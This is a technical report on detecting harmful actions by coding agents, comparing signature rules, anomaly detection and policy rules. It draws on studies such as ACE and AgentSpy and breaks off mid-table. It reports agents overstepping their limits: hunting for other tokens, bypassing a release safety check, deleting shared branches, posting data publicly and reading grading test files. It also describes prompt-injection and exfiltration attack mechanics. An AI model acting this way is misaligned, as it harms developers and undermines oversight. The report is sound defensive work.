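# Detecting malicious actions by coding agents: signature rules, anomaly detection and policy rules compared

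## Coding agents, harmful actions and the three kinds of detection

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by itself, reading files, editing them and running commands until it finishes the job or gets stuck. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. Developers often run these agents on their own computers, which also hold source code, cloud passwords and the keys to other machines. An agent that follows the wrong instructions, or does more than it was asked to, can leak those secrets or give an outsider access to the computer within seconds.

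Security teams have three main ways to detect harmful actions by coding agents. Signature rules match fixed patterns of known attacks. Anomaly detection flags behaviour that is unexpected in the session. Policy rules state what an organisation allows its agents to do. All three ideas, and many of their difficulties, are decades older than language models.

### How a coding agent acts

A language model only produces text. The software around it, the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex. The harness combines its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the developer's message into a prompt, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message to the developer or a tool call, which is a request to act, such as running a command in a particular folder. If the reply is a tool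 call, the harness carries out the request, adds the output to the prompt and sends everything to the model again. The cycle repeats until the model replies with a final message.

Suppose a developer types "fix the failing test". The model issues a tool call to run the test, and the harness runs it and returns the error. The model then issues separate calls to read the file named in the error, edit that file and run the test again. One message from the developer can lead to hundreds of tool calls. A session is one such run of the agent from start to finish, including all its actions.

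A coding agent's commands run with the developer's rights, so a command that the model requests can read a private key or delete a database if the developer can. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats this as the root of the problem. A sandbox narrows those rights by limiting which files and network addresses a program can reach, but it often has gaps. In January 2026, Bolin described Codex's sandbox as covering only the built-in tool for running commands. Tools from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, had to enforce their own limits.

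Everything the agent reads, including web pages, source files and error messages, ends up as text in the same prompt as the developer's request. The harness can label each piece to show how much weight the model should give it, but nothing in the loop guarantees that the model will follow those labels.

Many harnesses provide a hook, a point where an outside program can inspect a tool call and allow, block or question it. Detectors can also watch the operating system or the network.

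### Two standard attacks

A shell is a program that accepts typed commands and runs them. An intruder who wants a shell on someone else's computer would normally have to connect to it from outside, but firewalls block most incoming connections. In a reverse shell, a process on the victim's machine connects to the intruder's computer and gives the intruder a command line. This often works because firewalls usually restrict outgoing connections less. Once a coding agent has opened a reverse shell, the intruder can run commands with the agent's permissions and no longer needs the agent.

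Credential exfiltration means copying secrets off the machine. According to NVIDIA, the usual targets are tokens for online services, which are often stored in a settings file inside the project, and the keys a developer uses to log in to other systems. The theft takes moments, but the stolen key works from anywhere until someone revokes it.

Both attacks are hard to detect because their individual steps are ordinary. Agents open settings files because the code depends on them, and they use the network to download packages, read documentation and publish changes. The harm comes from combining these steps or from where the data is sent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of a command that uploads code to a repository, which is routine if the repository belongs to the team but leaks the code if the repository is public.

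### Where harmful actions come from

Outsiders can steer an agent by planting instructions in content it reads, which is called prompt injection. The content might be a code repository, a proposed change to one, a file of guidance for agents or a reply from an MCP server. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* describes an attack through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software and accepts them from outsiders. Researchers at Tenet Security submitted false reports containing instructions disguised as Sentry's own repair advice. The developer only had to ask an agent to fix the outstanding errors. The agent then fetched the false report through Sentry's MCP server and ran the recommended code with the developer's full privileges. Tenet claims an 85% success rate across the most popular agents, but it also sells security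 for agents, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

A tampered package or tool can cause harm without the agent following a hidden instruction. For example, a developer may ask the agent to install a software library that contains code that steals keys. NVIDIA describes two related attacks. Someone can add a poisoned hook to a shared repository, which affects everyone who copies it, or put an altered copy of a common program in a folder where later commands will find it. In all these cases the agent's tool call may look innocent, because the malicious code is in the program that the call starts. Controls inside the harness can inspect a command before it runs, but not what the resulting process goes on to do.

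The remaining cause is an agent doing more than anyone asked, with no outsider involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives several examples from the company's internal incident log. One agent hit a login error and began searching settings files and environment variables for other tokens. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. A third failed a safety check during a software release and tried again with an option that skips the check. Anthropic also reports a case in which an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent then considered publishing the document on a public code-sharing site.

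Anthropic separates the causes of harmful actions more finely. An overeager agent understands the goal but goes further than it should in pursuing it, while an honestly mistaken agent misjudges what its action will affect, for example by treating a shared resource as its own. A misaligned model would pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it does not currently see in practice. These distinctions matter less for detection because the actions can look identical. An agent searching for a spare token to finish its task may run the same commands that an attacker would have planted to steal one. Anthropic therefore blocks the action whatever the cause.

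Researchers have studied what agents read far more than what agents do. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About two thirds of them dealt with weaknesses in how models take in text, such as prompt injection, and only 4.7% dealt with weaknesses at the point of action, such as misuse of tools.

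### Three questions about an action

The three kinds of detection are easiest to tell apart by what each compares the agent's actions with.

| Kind of detection | Question about the action | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Signature rule | Does this match a known attack? | Patterns written from earlier attacks |
| Anomaly detection with a learned baseline | Is this unlike normal sessions? | Records of earlier behaviour |
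| Anomaly detection against the request | Does this serve what the user asked for? | The user's own words |
| Policy rule | Does our organisation permit this? | Rules that the organisation wrote |

A signature rule is a fixed pattern, written by someone who has seen an attack and worked out which features identify it. The rule fires on every action with those features, whoever is running the agent and whatever the task.

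Anomaly detection compares an agent's actions with a description of what should be happening, so it needs no description of the attack. One form uses a learned baseline, which is a record or model, built from earlier sessions, of which tools agents normally use, in what order and how often. A session that differs greatly from the baseline raises an alert. The other form checks each action against the user's request, usually with a second language model. For example, AlignmentCheck, a monitor published by Meta, uses a model to check whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal the user did not set, given the request and the agent's actions so far. Both forms take the context of the session into account, so the same command can pass in one session and fail in another. They can disagree when a user asks for something nobody has asked for before, because the agent's actions will be unusual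 compared with the baseline but consistent with the request.

A policy rule defines which actions are allowed, which are blocked and which need approval. An action can break the rule without being an attack. For example, a company may forbid agents to install packages from outside its approved collection, and the rule should fire even when the package is harmless and the developer asked for it by name.

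Suppose the agent repairing the developer's failing test reads a file of cloud passwords and sends the contents to an unfamiliar address. A signature rule catches this if someone has written a pattern covering this file and this way of sending it. A learned baseline may catch it because agents that repair tests seldom open that file. Comparing the action with the request may also catch it, because repairing a test gives the agent no reason to send passwords anywhere. A policy rule catches it if the organisation has closed the file to agents or restricted the addresses they may contact.

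The methods would handle another case from Anthropic's log differently. A user asked an agent to clean up old branches, meaning parallel versions of the code, and the agent started deleting branches on the shared server. This was not a known attack, so signature rules would probably miss it. Anomaly detection might miss it too, because deleting branches may be normal for that team and is clearly related to the request. Yet the user may have meant only the copies on the local machine, and the deletion was hard to reverse. Anthropic's check would block it because the request was too vague to authorise it. A policy that requires approval for every deletion on a shared server would also stop it, without having to interpret the request.

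### The older field of intrusion detection

These distinctions come from intrusion detection, the monitoring of computers for break-ins and abuse. Denning (1987) proposed a model of a real-time detection system based on the hypothesis that security violations show up as abnormal patterns in a computer's audit records, the log of who did what. The system would keep statistical profiles of how each subject, such as a user, normally interacts with each object, such as a file, and would apply rules to detect departures from those profiles. Learned baselines for coding agents take the same approach but profile an agent instead of a user.

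*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes the two main strategies recognised in the field at the time. Anomaly detection treats whatever is unusual for the monitored subject as suspect. Signature detection, which other writers call misuse detection, looks for behaviour defined in advance as undesirable. Signature detection here includes violations that are easy to write into a security policy, so it covers part of what this report treats separately as policy rules.

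Signature rules and policy rules are treated separately because a known attack is a matter of fact, whereas a policy is an organisation's choice. In the 1990s, researchers developed a third strategy that resembles policy rules, called specification-based detection. A person writes down what a program may legitimately do, and the detector flags everything else. A mail server, for instance, should only ever touch a short list of files. A coding agent has no natural specification like this because its legitimate work includes almost anything a developer might do, so the organisation has to set the limits.

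Comparing an agent's actions with the user's request has less precedent in intrusion detection. Denning's profiles could describe what a person usually did, but the audit records didn't show what that person was trying to do at a given time. With a coding agent, the user states this in the prompt.

### Measuring a detector

Tests of detectors often use three measures. Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks. Axelsson calls recall the "detection rate" and precision the "Bayesian detection rate".

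The fourth measure, AUROC, applies to detectors that give each case a score and raise an alert when the score is above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless cases. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate shows this trade-off at every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under the resulting curve. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

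Recall, the false-positive rate and AUROC do not depend on how common attacks are. Precision does. If π is the share of cases that are attacks, then

precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate).

The first term counts the true alerts and the last term counts the false ones. When π is tiny, benign actions vastly outnumber malicious ones, so even a small false-positive rate can produce far more false alerts than true ones.

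These definitions are awkward to apply to policy rules. An alert about a harmless package from a forbidden source correctly reports a policy violation, but it is a false positive if the goal is to detect attacks. A policy rule's precision is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the tester counted policy violations or attacks as true positives.

### Why most alerts can be false

The best-known argument about detection in practice is Axelsson's, which can be applied to coding agents. If 10 of 100,000 sessions are hostile, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 9 of the hostile sessions and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones. The security team therefore receives about 1,009 alerts, of which 9 are real, a precision of 0.9%.

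Better recall would hardly help. A detector that caught all 10 attacks at the same false-positive rate would still have a precision of about 1%. The false-positive rate has to fall, and it has to fall a long way:

| False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 0.009% | 9 | about 9 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 9 | about 1 | 90% |

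For half the alerts to be real, there can be only 9 false alerts alongside the 9 true ones. That is a false-alarm rate of 9 in 99,990, or 0.009%, which is less than a hundredth of the rate we started with.

Axelsson's example was a small computer installation that produced a million audit records a day and suffered two intrusions, each touching about ten records. Even with perfect recall, about two thirds of the alarms would be real if the detector raised one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, and about 2% would be real if it raised one per 1,000. Nobody had tested how many false alarms people will tolerate in computer security, so he used studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings are false.

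The weak point of the argument is its assumed base rate of 10 hostile sessions in 100,000, because no one has a reliable figure for coding agents. If 1 session in 100 were hostile, the same detector would have a precision of about 48%, which a team could accept. Unprompted overreach may well be more common than attack, so the base rate would be higher for a detector meant to catch both. But the argument still holds for any plausible rate of attacks alone, since an organisation would hardly need a detector to notice that a large share of its sessions were under attack.

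The meaning of a false-positive rate also depends on the unit counted, because 1% per session is very different from 1% per tool call. If a session contains 100 harmless calls and the errors are independent, a rate of 1% per call gives a 63% chance of at least one false alert in the session. Real errors tend to cluster, since one harmless habit can trigger the same rule repeatedly, so the share of sessions affected would probably be lower than 63%, but it would still be far above 1%.

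In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. None of the evaluations varied that share. They then examined their own detectors at lower attack rates. One had an AUROC of 0.879, with a recall of 77% and a false-positive rate of 19%. By the formula above, its precision is 80% on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless sessions, but only 7.6% when attacks make up 2% of sessions, or about twelve false alerts for every true one.

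Precision also depends on which harmless sessions the test includes. At the same 2% attack rate, Abbasi and colleagues found a precision of 11.7% when the harmless sessions were all plainly benign and 3.9% when they were all "hard negatives", harmless cases that are difficult to tell from attacks. Coding agents often do legitimate work that looks suspicious, such as changing passwords or testing network connections, so a test that leaves out such work will overstate the detector's precision.

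### Blocking before the action, alerting after it

A detector at a hook can stop a tool call before it runs, while one that reads logs can only raise an alert afterwards, sometimes when the session is already over. The arithmetic of false positives is the same for both, but the consequences of an error differ.

If alerts go to an analyst who needs ten minutes to dismiss each false one, the 1,000 false alerts in the example take about 167 hours, roughly a month of one person's work, to find nine attacks. Teams with that workload start to skim, and a flagged attack that nobody reviews is effectively missed. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same problem in ordinary computer systems, where acting on every signal is expensive when attackers are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

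Even a correct alert can come too late to prevent harm. The recall that Abbasi and colleagues report measures how many hijacked sessions were identified after the fact, not how much harm was prevented. If the agent has sent a key to a stranger, an alert is still valuable because the team can revoke the key and find out what the stranger did with it, but the team can't undo the loss of any data already taken.

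If a blocking check misses a harmful action, the action runs, perhaps while the developer is looking elsewhere because they rely on the check. The effect of a false block depends on what the harness does next. Ending the session could throw away hours of work. Asking the developer is less disruptive each time, but the questions add up. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, which suggests that many have stopped reading them. In auto mode, an automated check replaces most of these prompts. It returns the refusal to the agent with a reason, and the agent usually finds another way to do the job. Anthropic says a false block then leads to a single retry, so 1,000 false blocks over 100,000 sessions would add very little work.

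Letting an agent continue after a refusal is risky because a hijacked agent can try again. Auto mode therefore returns the decision to a human after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. If no human is available, the harness ends the run.

A check that blocks actions also has less information than a review of the finished session. It sees the session only up to the action in question, and it must decide quickly to avoid holding up the agent. When an agent opens a settings file, for example, the upload that would reveal the theft has not happened yet. A later review can see both steps and take more time. A team that uses one detector for both blocking and alerts will probably want a lower threshold for blocking, where a false alarm makes the agent retry, than for alerts, where each false alarm takes up an analyst's time.

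## What a detector can see: tool calls, system calls and network traffic

A detector can miss an attack because it misclassifies the evidence or because it never receives it. Suppose an agent runs a project's tests, and the test script copies a private key to a stranger's server. A signature rule that flags reads of private keys will miss this if it receives only tool calls, because the only tool call is "run the tests". Neither a better pattern nor a language model would help if given the same tool calls. The original rule would work if it received system calls, because the script must make a system call that names the key file to open it.

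These two kinds of blind spot are easy to confuse because products usually combine one method with one place of observation. For example, a language model may read the conversation while signature rules run on system calls. If the signature rules catch more attacks in a test, the reason may be the rules themselves or that system calls show more of the attack than the conversation does. In principle, any of the methods can work on any of the records described below.

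### The conversation and its tool calls

The conversation contains the developer's request, everything the agent reads, its tool calls and their results. It is the best record of what the agent is supposed to be doing, and the only one that contains the text of a prompt injection. *AI coding agents are running on your machines* (Hernández and Lo Prete, 2026) points out that the injection takes effect inside the language model. The operating system registers only what the agent does as a result.

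The agent's log records each tool call, but not what a program does after the call starts it. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a poisoned skill for checking citations. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. In this one, an attacker has added a line telling the agent to refresh a cache by running a script. The agent's log shows one command that finishes without an error, while the system calls show a program opening the user's private login key and connecting to an outside server.

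Harmless work leaves similar gaps. In a session that Hernández and Lo Prete recorded, the agent went through five rounds of tool use in ten seconds and the machine started 64 programs, while the developer saw a single reply. A hook can fill some of these gaps by reading a script before the harness runs it, but the script may download code or start another program that the hook has not examined.

Session logs are also hard to use for detection. According to *Soei* (2026), they differ between vendors, are incomplete, change format without notice and may contain secrets. Some model providers also encrypt the model's reasoning, so a reviewer can see only its actions.

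### System calls

A program has to make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. A monitor that records these calls for the agent and every process it starts therefore also captures what the test script does. On Linux, the monitor can use eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel, or attach a tracer to the agent's processes. Neither method depends on the harness keeping an accurate log, although an agent with enough rights could interfere with the monitor.

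A detector usually can't see the reason for an action. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a change to the computer's list of scheduled tasks, which may be harmless or malicious depending on what the user asked for. Bühler and colleagues had the same problem when two of them reviewed system-level reports on 88 combinations of task and model in which the agent had passed every test in all three runs. The reviewers flagged 16 combinations for activity unrelated to the task, including six in which the agent had read the test files used to grade it. When they couldn't tell from the reports what the agent was trying to do, they consulted the conversation.

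Local system calls also reveal little about actions on other machines. If an agent asks a cloud service to delete a database, the deletion happens on the provider's computers, and the developer's machine only makes a network connection. The deletion may still be explicit in the tool call.

### Network traffic

A network monitor shows which outside addresses a machine contacted, when, and how much data it sent. If the monitor runs on separate equipment, it can keep working after an attacker takes over the developer's computer. But it usually can't tell which program sent the data, and encryption hides the contents. For example, a team's private repository and a public one may be on the same hosting site, so uploading code to either would look much the same to the monitor. An attack that only deletes local files may produce no traffic.

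Network traffic can show that an agent uploaded data to a public site, but not why. Bühler and colleagues describe a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent had retrieved the correct data but then uploaded it to a public text-sharing site without permission. It wanted a web address that its browser tool could cite. A reviewer would need the conversation to recognise that the agent was overeager rather than stealing data.

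A monitor on the machine itself can read messages before they are encrypted. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used this to capture an agent's exchanges with its model and set them beside its system calls, without changing the harness. In one test, a project's instructions led the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and a second language model flagged the actions as inconsistent with the agent's task. This was a single staged attack, so it does not show how often the approach would fail.

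### The ACE experiment

The most direct evidence on what each record contributes comes from Agent Cross-Layer Evidence (ACE), a collection of 4,047 recorded sessions. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, with each session in its own container, an isolated environment with separate files and processes. The application evidence is the conversation and the list of tools offered by the MCP servers. The kernel evidence is a trace of 15 kinds of system call, averaging about 3,500 events per session. This trace includes network connections, so ACE does not test network traffic separately.

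ACE covers 17 threat models, each describing how an attack arrives and what it aims to do. Some attacks arrive through a tampered MCP server, and others through instructions planted in a file, web page, memory file or retrieved document. In others, the user asks for something harmful under an innocent pretext. For three of the 17 threat models, the agent never carried out the attack. King and colleagues sorted the attacks into 12 mechanics by what a monitor could observe, so an injected command belongs to the same mechanic whether it came from a file or a web page. They used fake passwords and intercepted all outgoing traffic to keep the attacks harmless.

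Planting an attack does not mean that the agent will carry it out. Nearly every attack therefore came with a written test of whether it had happened, such as the trace showing that a process opened a password file and then sent data to the attacker's address. The outcome determined each session's label:

| What happened in the session | Sessions | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The attack passed its test | 1,358 | Attack |
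| There was no attack | 1,225 | Harmless |
| The agent never used the poisoned tool or content | 1,002 | Harmless |
| The attack was of a kind that leaves no trace in either record | 66 | Harmless |
| The agent used the poisoned tool or content, but the attack did not pass its test | 396 | Excluded |

This labelling probably somewhat overstates how well the detectors would work in the field, because an attack only counts if it left a trace in the records the detectors read. Counting the excluded sessions as attacks lowered the AUROC of King and colleagues' trained detectors only slightly, by at most 0.045.

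A more serious worry is that the labels favour kernel evidence, because the tests for 70 of the 141 attack designs used only system calls. King and colleagues checked this by rescoring the detectors on 239 attacks that appeared in the application evidence, some of which also appeared in the kernel evidence. On unfamiliar attacks, at least five of the seven trained detectors still did better with kernel evidence.

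### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks

King and colleagues compared ten detectors, from conventional classifiers to language models, on application evidence, kernel evidence and both. In the easier test, the training data included examples of every mechanic. For the harder test, they grouped the mechanics into seven families and removed one family at a time from the training data, along with harmless sessions from the same MCP servers or built-in tools. They tested the detectors on the missing family. The harder test is closer to what a security team faces when a new kind of attack appears.

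When the attacks were familiar, XGBoost, a conventional classifier, had an AUROC of 0.922 on application evidence, 0.931 on kernel evidence and 0.988 on both together. On unfamiliar attacks, these figures fell to 0.703, 0.750 and 0.850, so the drop was smallest with both kinds of evidence.

Adding kernel evidence to application evidence improved all ten detectors on unfamiliar attacks. The reverse, adding application evidence to kernel evidence, clearly helped four detectors and clearly hurt one, while the differences for the other five were within the margin of error. More evidence can hurt when a detector learns from details that don't carry over to new attacks.

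The detector that did worse with both was Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that King and colleagues had trained for the task. On kernel evidence alone, it had the highest score of any detector on unfamiliar attacks, 0.922, but this fell to 0.759 when they hid most network addresses and temporary file names in training and testing. Some of these details would be useful in practice, such as the destination of an upload, but a real attack would not use the laboratory's made-up addresses. XGBoost received only counts, such as the number of different addresses, so its score of 0.750 on kernel evidence did not depend on recognising particular addresses or file names.

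### Results by attack mechanic

The differences between mechanics are more informative than the overall scores. Each figure in this table is the average AUROC of the ten detectors on familiar attacks.

| Mechanic | Attack sessions | Application | Kernel | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running an injected command | 264 | 0.812 | 0.846 | 0.915 |
| Reading credentials directly | 227 | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
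| Silent exfiltration through logging | 244 | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Exhausting the machine's resources | 109 | 0.915 | 0.939 | 0.973 |
| Poisoning an audit log | 11 | 0.608 | 0.932 | 0.954 |
| Tampering with a tool's declared inputs | 85 | 0.672 | 0.844 | 0.867 |
| Injection through tool descriptions | 113 | 0.783 | 0.756 | 0.902 |
| Injection through retrieved documents | 53 | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
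| Writing files as injected text directs | 162 | 0.967 | 0.962 | 0.970 |
| Redirecting data to another address | 37 | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.871 |
| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 29 | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |
| Persistence in several stages | 24 | 0.883 | 0.867 | 0.982 |

In silent exfiltration through logging, an attack reads a secret and writes it to a log while the agent carries on with its normal work. Neither step appears in the conversation. The ten detectors use very different methods, but they average 0.586 on application evidence, barely better than guessing, and 0.976 on kernel evidence. The weak result is therefore much more likely to be caused by where the detectors look than by any particular method.

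Injection through retrieved documents reverses the order, with 0.906 on application evidence and 0.703 on kernel evidence. The attack changes text, and King and colleagues found no distinctive pattern of system calls accompanying it. Monitoring only the operating system would therefore be weak against this attack, while monitoring only the conversation would be weak against silent exfiltration.

Neither application evidence nor kernel evidence is enough on its own to detect attacks that manipulate the agent's preferences to bias its choices. The detection scores are 0.687 with application evidence, 0.701 with kernel evidence and 0.834 with both. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only 29 attack sessions. The figures for audit-log poisoning are even less certain because they are based on 11 attacks.

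Both records miss attacks in which a tool returns false results, leaks information through the timing of its calls or hides a message in whitespace. King and colleagues would need other sensors to catch these. They also recorded each server's tool list only at the start of a session, so they would miss a server that changed its tool descriptions during the session.

The laboratory setting also limits the results. Attackers' connections always succeeded because the intercepting system answered them. A real server might refuse or not respond, which would leave a different trace. Nearly all the results come from one model in one harness, though King and colleagues also ran a smaller test with another agent. The detectors scored sessions only after they had finished. Attacks made up 37% of the scored sessions, so the detectors' precision would be much lower where attacks are rare.

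### AgentSpy's fixed rules

AgentSpy also observes the agent from outside, but it uses fixed rules instead of a trained detector. Bühler and colleagues run the agent in a small virtual machine and record what every process does. The rules flag any process that reads secrets, changes files outside the project folder, runs a program from an untrusted location, gains extra privileges or contacts a host that is not on the task's list of allowed hosts.

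The test of AgentSpy's rules used one case each of data theft, data destruction, denial of service, malware and a backdoor from Skill-Inject, a benchmark of attacks hidden in skills. Codex attempted each task five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it. It carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction. AgentSpy flagged 14 of those 18, a recall of 78%, and raised no alert in the other 32 runs.

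All four misses came from the backdoor case. The malicious script added an outside repository as a place the project could send its code, but the agent never sent anything there. The rules allowed the change because it stayed inside the project folder. Bühler and colleagues suggest a custom rule that flags any new repository address in a task that has no need for one. The monitor was placed where it could observe the change, so the misses came from the rules. Rules were also the weak point in ACE, where the standard rules of Falco, a widely used open-source monitor, did little better than chance on kernel evidence.

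This small test had no false alarms in 32 harmless runs, but the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 9%, even if the runs were independent. They may not be, because they repeated the same five tasks. The harmless runs also needed few outside connections. Many coding tasks download packages or read documentation online, so they would need a longer list of permitted hosts, and each added host would give an attacker another possible route out.

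### Tying system calls to a session

A monitor that records system calls must also work out which session each call belongs to, a problem known as attribution. Mistakes affect the three methods differently. A signature rule can detect a reverse shell without information about who started it. A learned baseline or a comparison with the user's request needs events from the right session, because a missing event can hide an attack and one from another session can make harmless work look suspicious. A policy rule also needs correct attribution if the policy restricts agents but not developers.

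Containers make it easy to attribute an event to a session. In ACE, each container has its own set of processes and its own tracer, which follows everything that the agent's first process starts. King and colleagues tested this by running three sessions side by side, ten times, with a different tag in each session's commands and files. None of the 8,240 recorded events contained a tag from another session. Working out which tool call caused an event is harder, and they did not attempt it.

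The method does not cover agents started directly on a shared machine, agents already running when recording begins, or agents built into code editors and desktop applications. These setups are common on a developer's workstation, where the developer, the editor and several agents may all run the same programs under one user account. A command that the developer types can look identical to one from an agent unless the monitor tracks which process started it.

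Identifying the agent's own process takes some effort. Hernández and Lo Prete, of the security company Sysdig, found that three popular agents appear differently at the operating-system level. Codex runs as a separate program, for example, while Gemini CLI runs inside Node, which many unrelated programs also use. To identify each agent reliably, they had to map where it was installed and which processes normally started it.

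From there, the monitor can follow the processes that the agent starts. AgentSight also looks for system calls within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply from the model, and for file names, addresses or commands from the reply that reappear in a system call.

These clues fail when an attack is delayed. Bao and colleagues describe a hijacked agent that schedules a task to open a reverse shell an hour later. By then the agent may have finished, and the task runs under the operating system's scheduler. A monitor covering the whole machine would still record the reverse shell, but it could not use these clues to trace the shell to the agent.

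Bao and colleagues' own system, AgentLoupe, deals with this by labelling files and network connections as well as processes. Each new prompt to the model gets its own label, which passes to the processes the agent starts and the files they write. Any other process that later opens one of those files takes on the label too. In one staged attack, the labels let the researchers trace the delayed reverse shell back to the exchange with the model that had caused it. In another, they traced a malicious command to an earlier session that had planted it in a guidance file. AgentLoupe slowed the agent by 8% at most.

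If an agent edits a file that many programs read, the label could spread to a lot of unrelated activity. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label with each prompt and keeping only a link to the old one, but Bao and colleagues have not measured how often it labels the wrong events or misses ones it should label.

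## Signature rules for known attacks

A reverse shell looks much the same regardless of who starts it or what the session is for, so it is a good target for a signature rule. How well the rule works depends largely on whether its pattern matches the command's text or the command's effect on the machine.

### The parts of a rule

Falco, the open-source monitor that King and colleagues included in their ACE experiment, has a rule to protect the SSH folder, which holds the keys a developer uses to log in to other computers. In Falco's *Default Rules*, it has these parts:

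| Part | Purpose | In the SSH rule |
|---|---|---|
| Event type | Selects the events to check | A program opens a file or folder for reading |
| Fields | Supply details of the event | The file's location and the program's name |
| Condition | States what must be true for a match | The file is in an SSH folder and the program is not an SSH program |
| Exceptions | Remove known harmless cases | Activities that the organisation has listed |
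| Severity | Ranks the alert | Error |
| Response | States what happens on a match | An alert naming the file, the program, its parent and the user |

When an event arrives, Falco checks its type, fills in the fields and works out whether the condition is true or false. It does not assign a score.

Other tools vary their response by rule or by file. Prempti applies Falco rules to an agent's tool calls and can block a call if the matching rule is tagged for blocking. CloneGuard scans the files an agent reads and tracks its tool calls. According to CloneGuard's *Detection Engine*, it blocks on a high-severity match in a file that gives agents guidance, but only warns about the same match in a project's README file. It lowers the severity further in test files, presumably because developers often put suspicious-looking text there on purpose.

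### Wording or behaviour

One of Prempti's rules stops an agent from piping a program's output into a shell, which would run it as commands. Attackers use this to run a script as soon as it downloads. The rule fires if the agent calls its command tool and the command contains any of several short strings. Grasso's *Introducing Prempti* gives a version with three strings. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, published one with seven, mostly to allow for differences in spacing.

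A rule like this covers only the wordings its author thought of, and it can also match harmless commands. One of the strings is the pipe symbol followed by "sh", the name of a common shell. The name of a standard checksum program also starts with "sh", so both versions, as published, would block an agent from piping a downloaded file into that program to check that the file is intact.

A reverse shell can be described by where its input and output go, without referring to the wording of the command. Every process has a standard input and standard channels for output and error messages. In an ordinary shell these lead to the developer's terminal or to the program that started the shell, but in the simplest kind of reverse shell they lead to a network connection, through which an intruder sends commands and receives the results.

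Pellitteri and Susini (2025), in *Hunting reverse shells*, explain a rule built on this. It fires when all of the following are true:

- A new program has just started, and it is one of eight common shells.
- Its standard input is a network connection.
- Its output or its error messages go to the same connection.

Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a similar detector, which looks for standard input bound to a remote connection. Aqua Security's monitor Tracee looks for a process that connects to an address and then duplicates the connection. According to Aqua Security's *Process standard input/output over socket detected*, the alert gives the address and the standard channel involved.

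These rules work whatever language the attacker used and however they disguised the command. They also suit coding agents, because a shell that takes its input from an outside computer is much rarer in development work than an ordinary new shell. An alert for every new shell would be useless, since Hernández and Lo Prete found that all three agents they studied start a short-lived shell for each command.

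Even so, a rule about behaviour covers only the mechanism it describes. Pellitteri and Susini identify two other kinds of reverse shell. In one, a separate process passes data between the network and the shell. In the other, a program runs the intruder's commands without starting a shell. Their employer, the security company Sysdig, uses additional rules for these. The rule for the simplest kind also fires only after the shell has started, whereas a text pattern checked at a hook can stop the command before it runs.

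### A credential read followed by a transmission

A rule against credential theft can detect when a program reads a credential, when it sends the credential elsewhere, or when it does both in sequence. Falco's SSH rule detects only the read. It can fire before the key leaves the machine, but it will also fire if an agent opens the SSH folder to find out why a login fails. Google Cloud has a detector for programs that copy files to other computers, which would catch some thefts during transmission but would also flag legitimate transfers.

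CloneGuard connects the steps with a sequence rule. When the agent reads a sensitive file, CloneGuard marks the session. If the agent later fetches a web page or uses a command-line download tool to contact an outside address, the rule matches. The mark lasts for the whole session, so unrelated steps in between don't prevent a match. CloneGuard enforces this rule, but only warns when the agent calls an MCP tool after a sensitive read.

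The mark shows that the agent read a secret, but not that the later request contained it. Suppose an agent repairing a database connection opens a settings file that contains a password, then looks up the database's documentation online. It has completed the sequence without doing anything wrong. Such false matches become more likely the longer a session runs.

King and colleagues used a similar sequence to decide which of their planted attacks had succeeded. Their sequence could be very precise because they had chosen the attacker's address. A security team rarely knows the address in advance, so its rule has to cover any unfamiliar destination and will produce more false alarms.

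CloneGuard's sequence rules also work only on tool calls, so they would miss a test script that both reads and sends the key.

### Rule sets in use

The Falco team introduced Prempti in May 2026 as an experimental project. It started with support for Claude Code, with Codex to follow. It checks each tool call at a hook, and its default rules cover six areas:

| Area | What the rules look for |
|---|---|
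| Working folder | Access to files outside the session's project |
| Sensitive locations | Reads or writes of login keys, cloud credentials and similar files |
| Sandbox | Attempts to switch off the agent's own sandbox |
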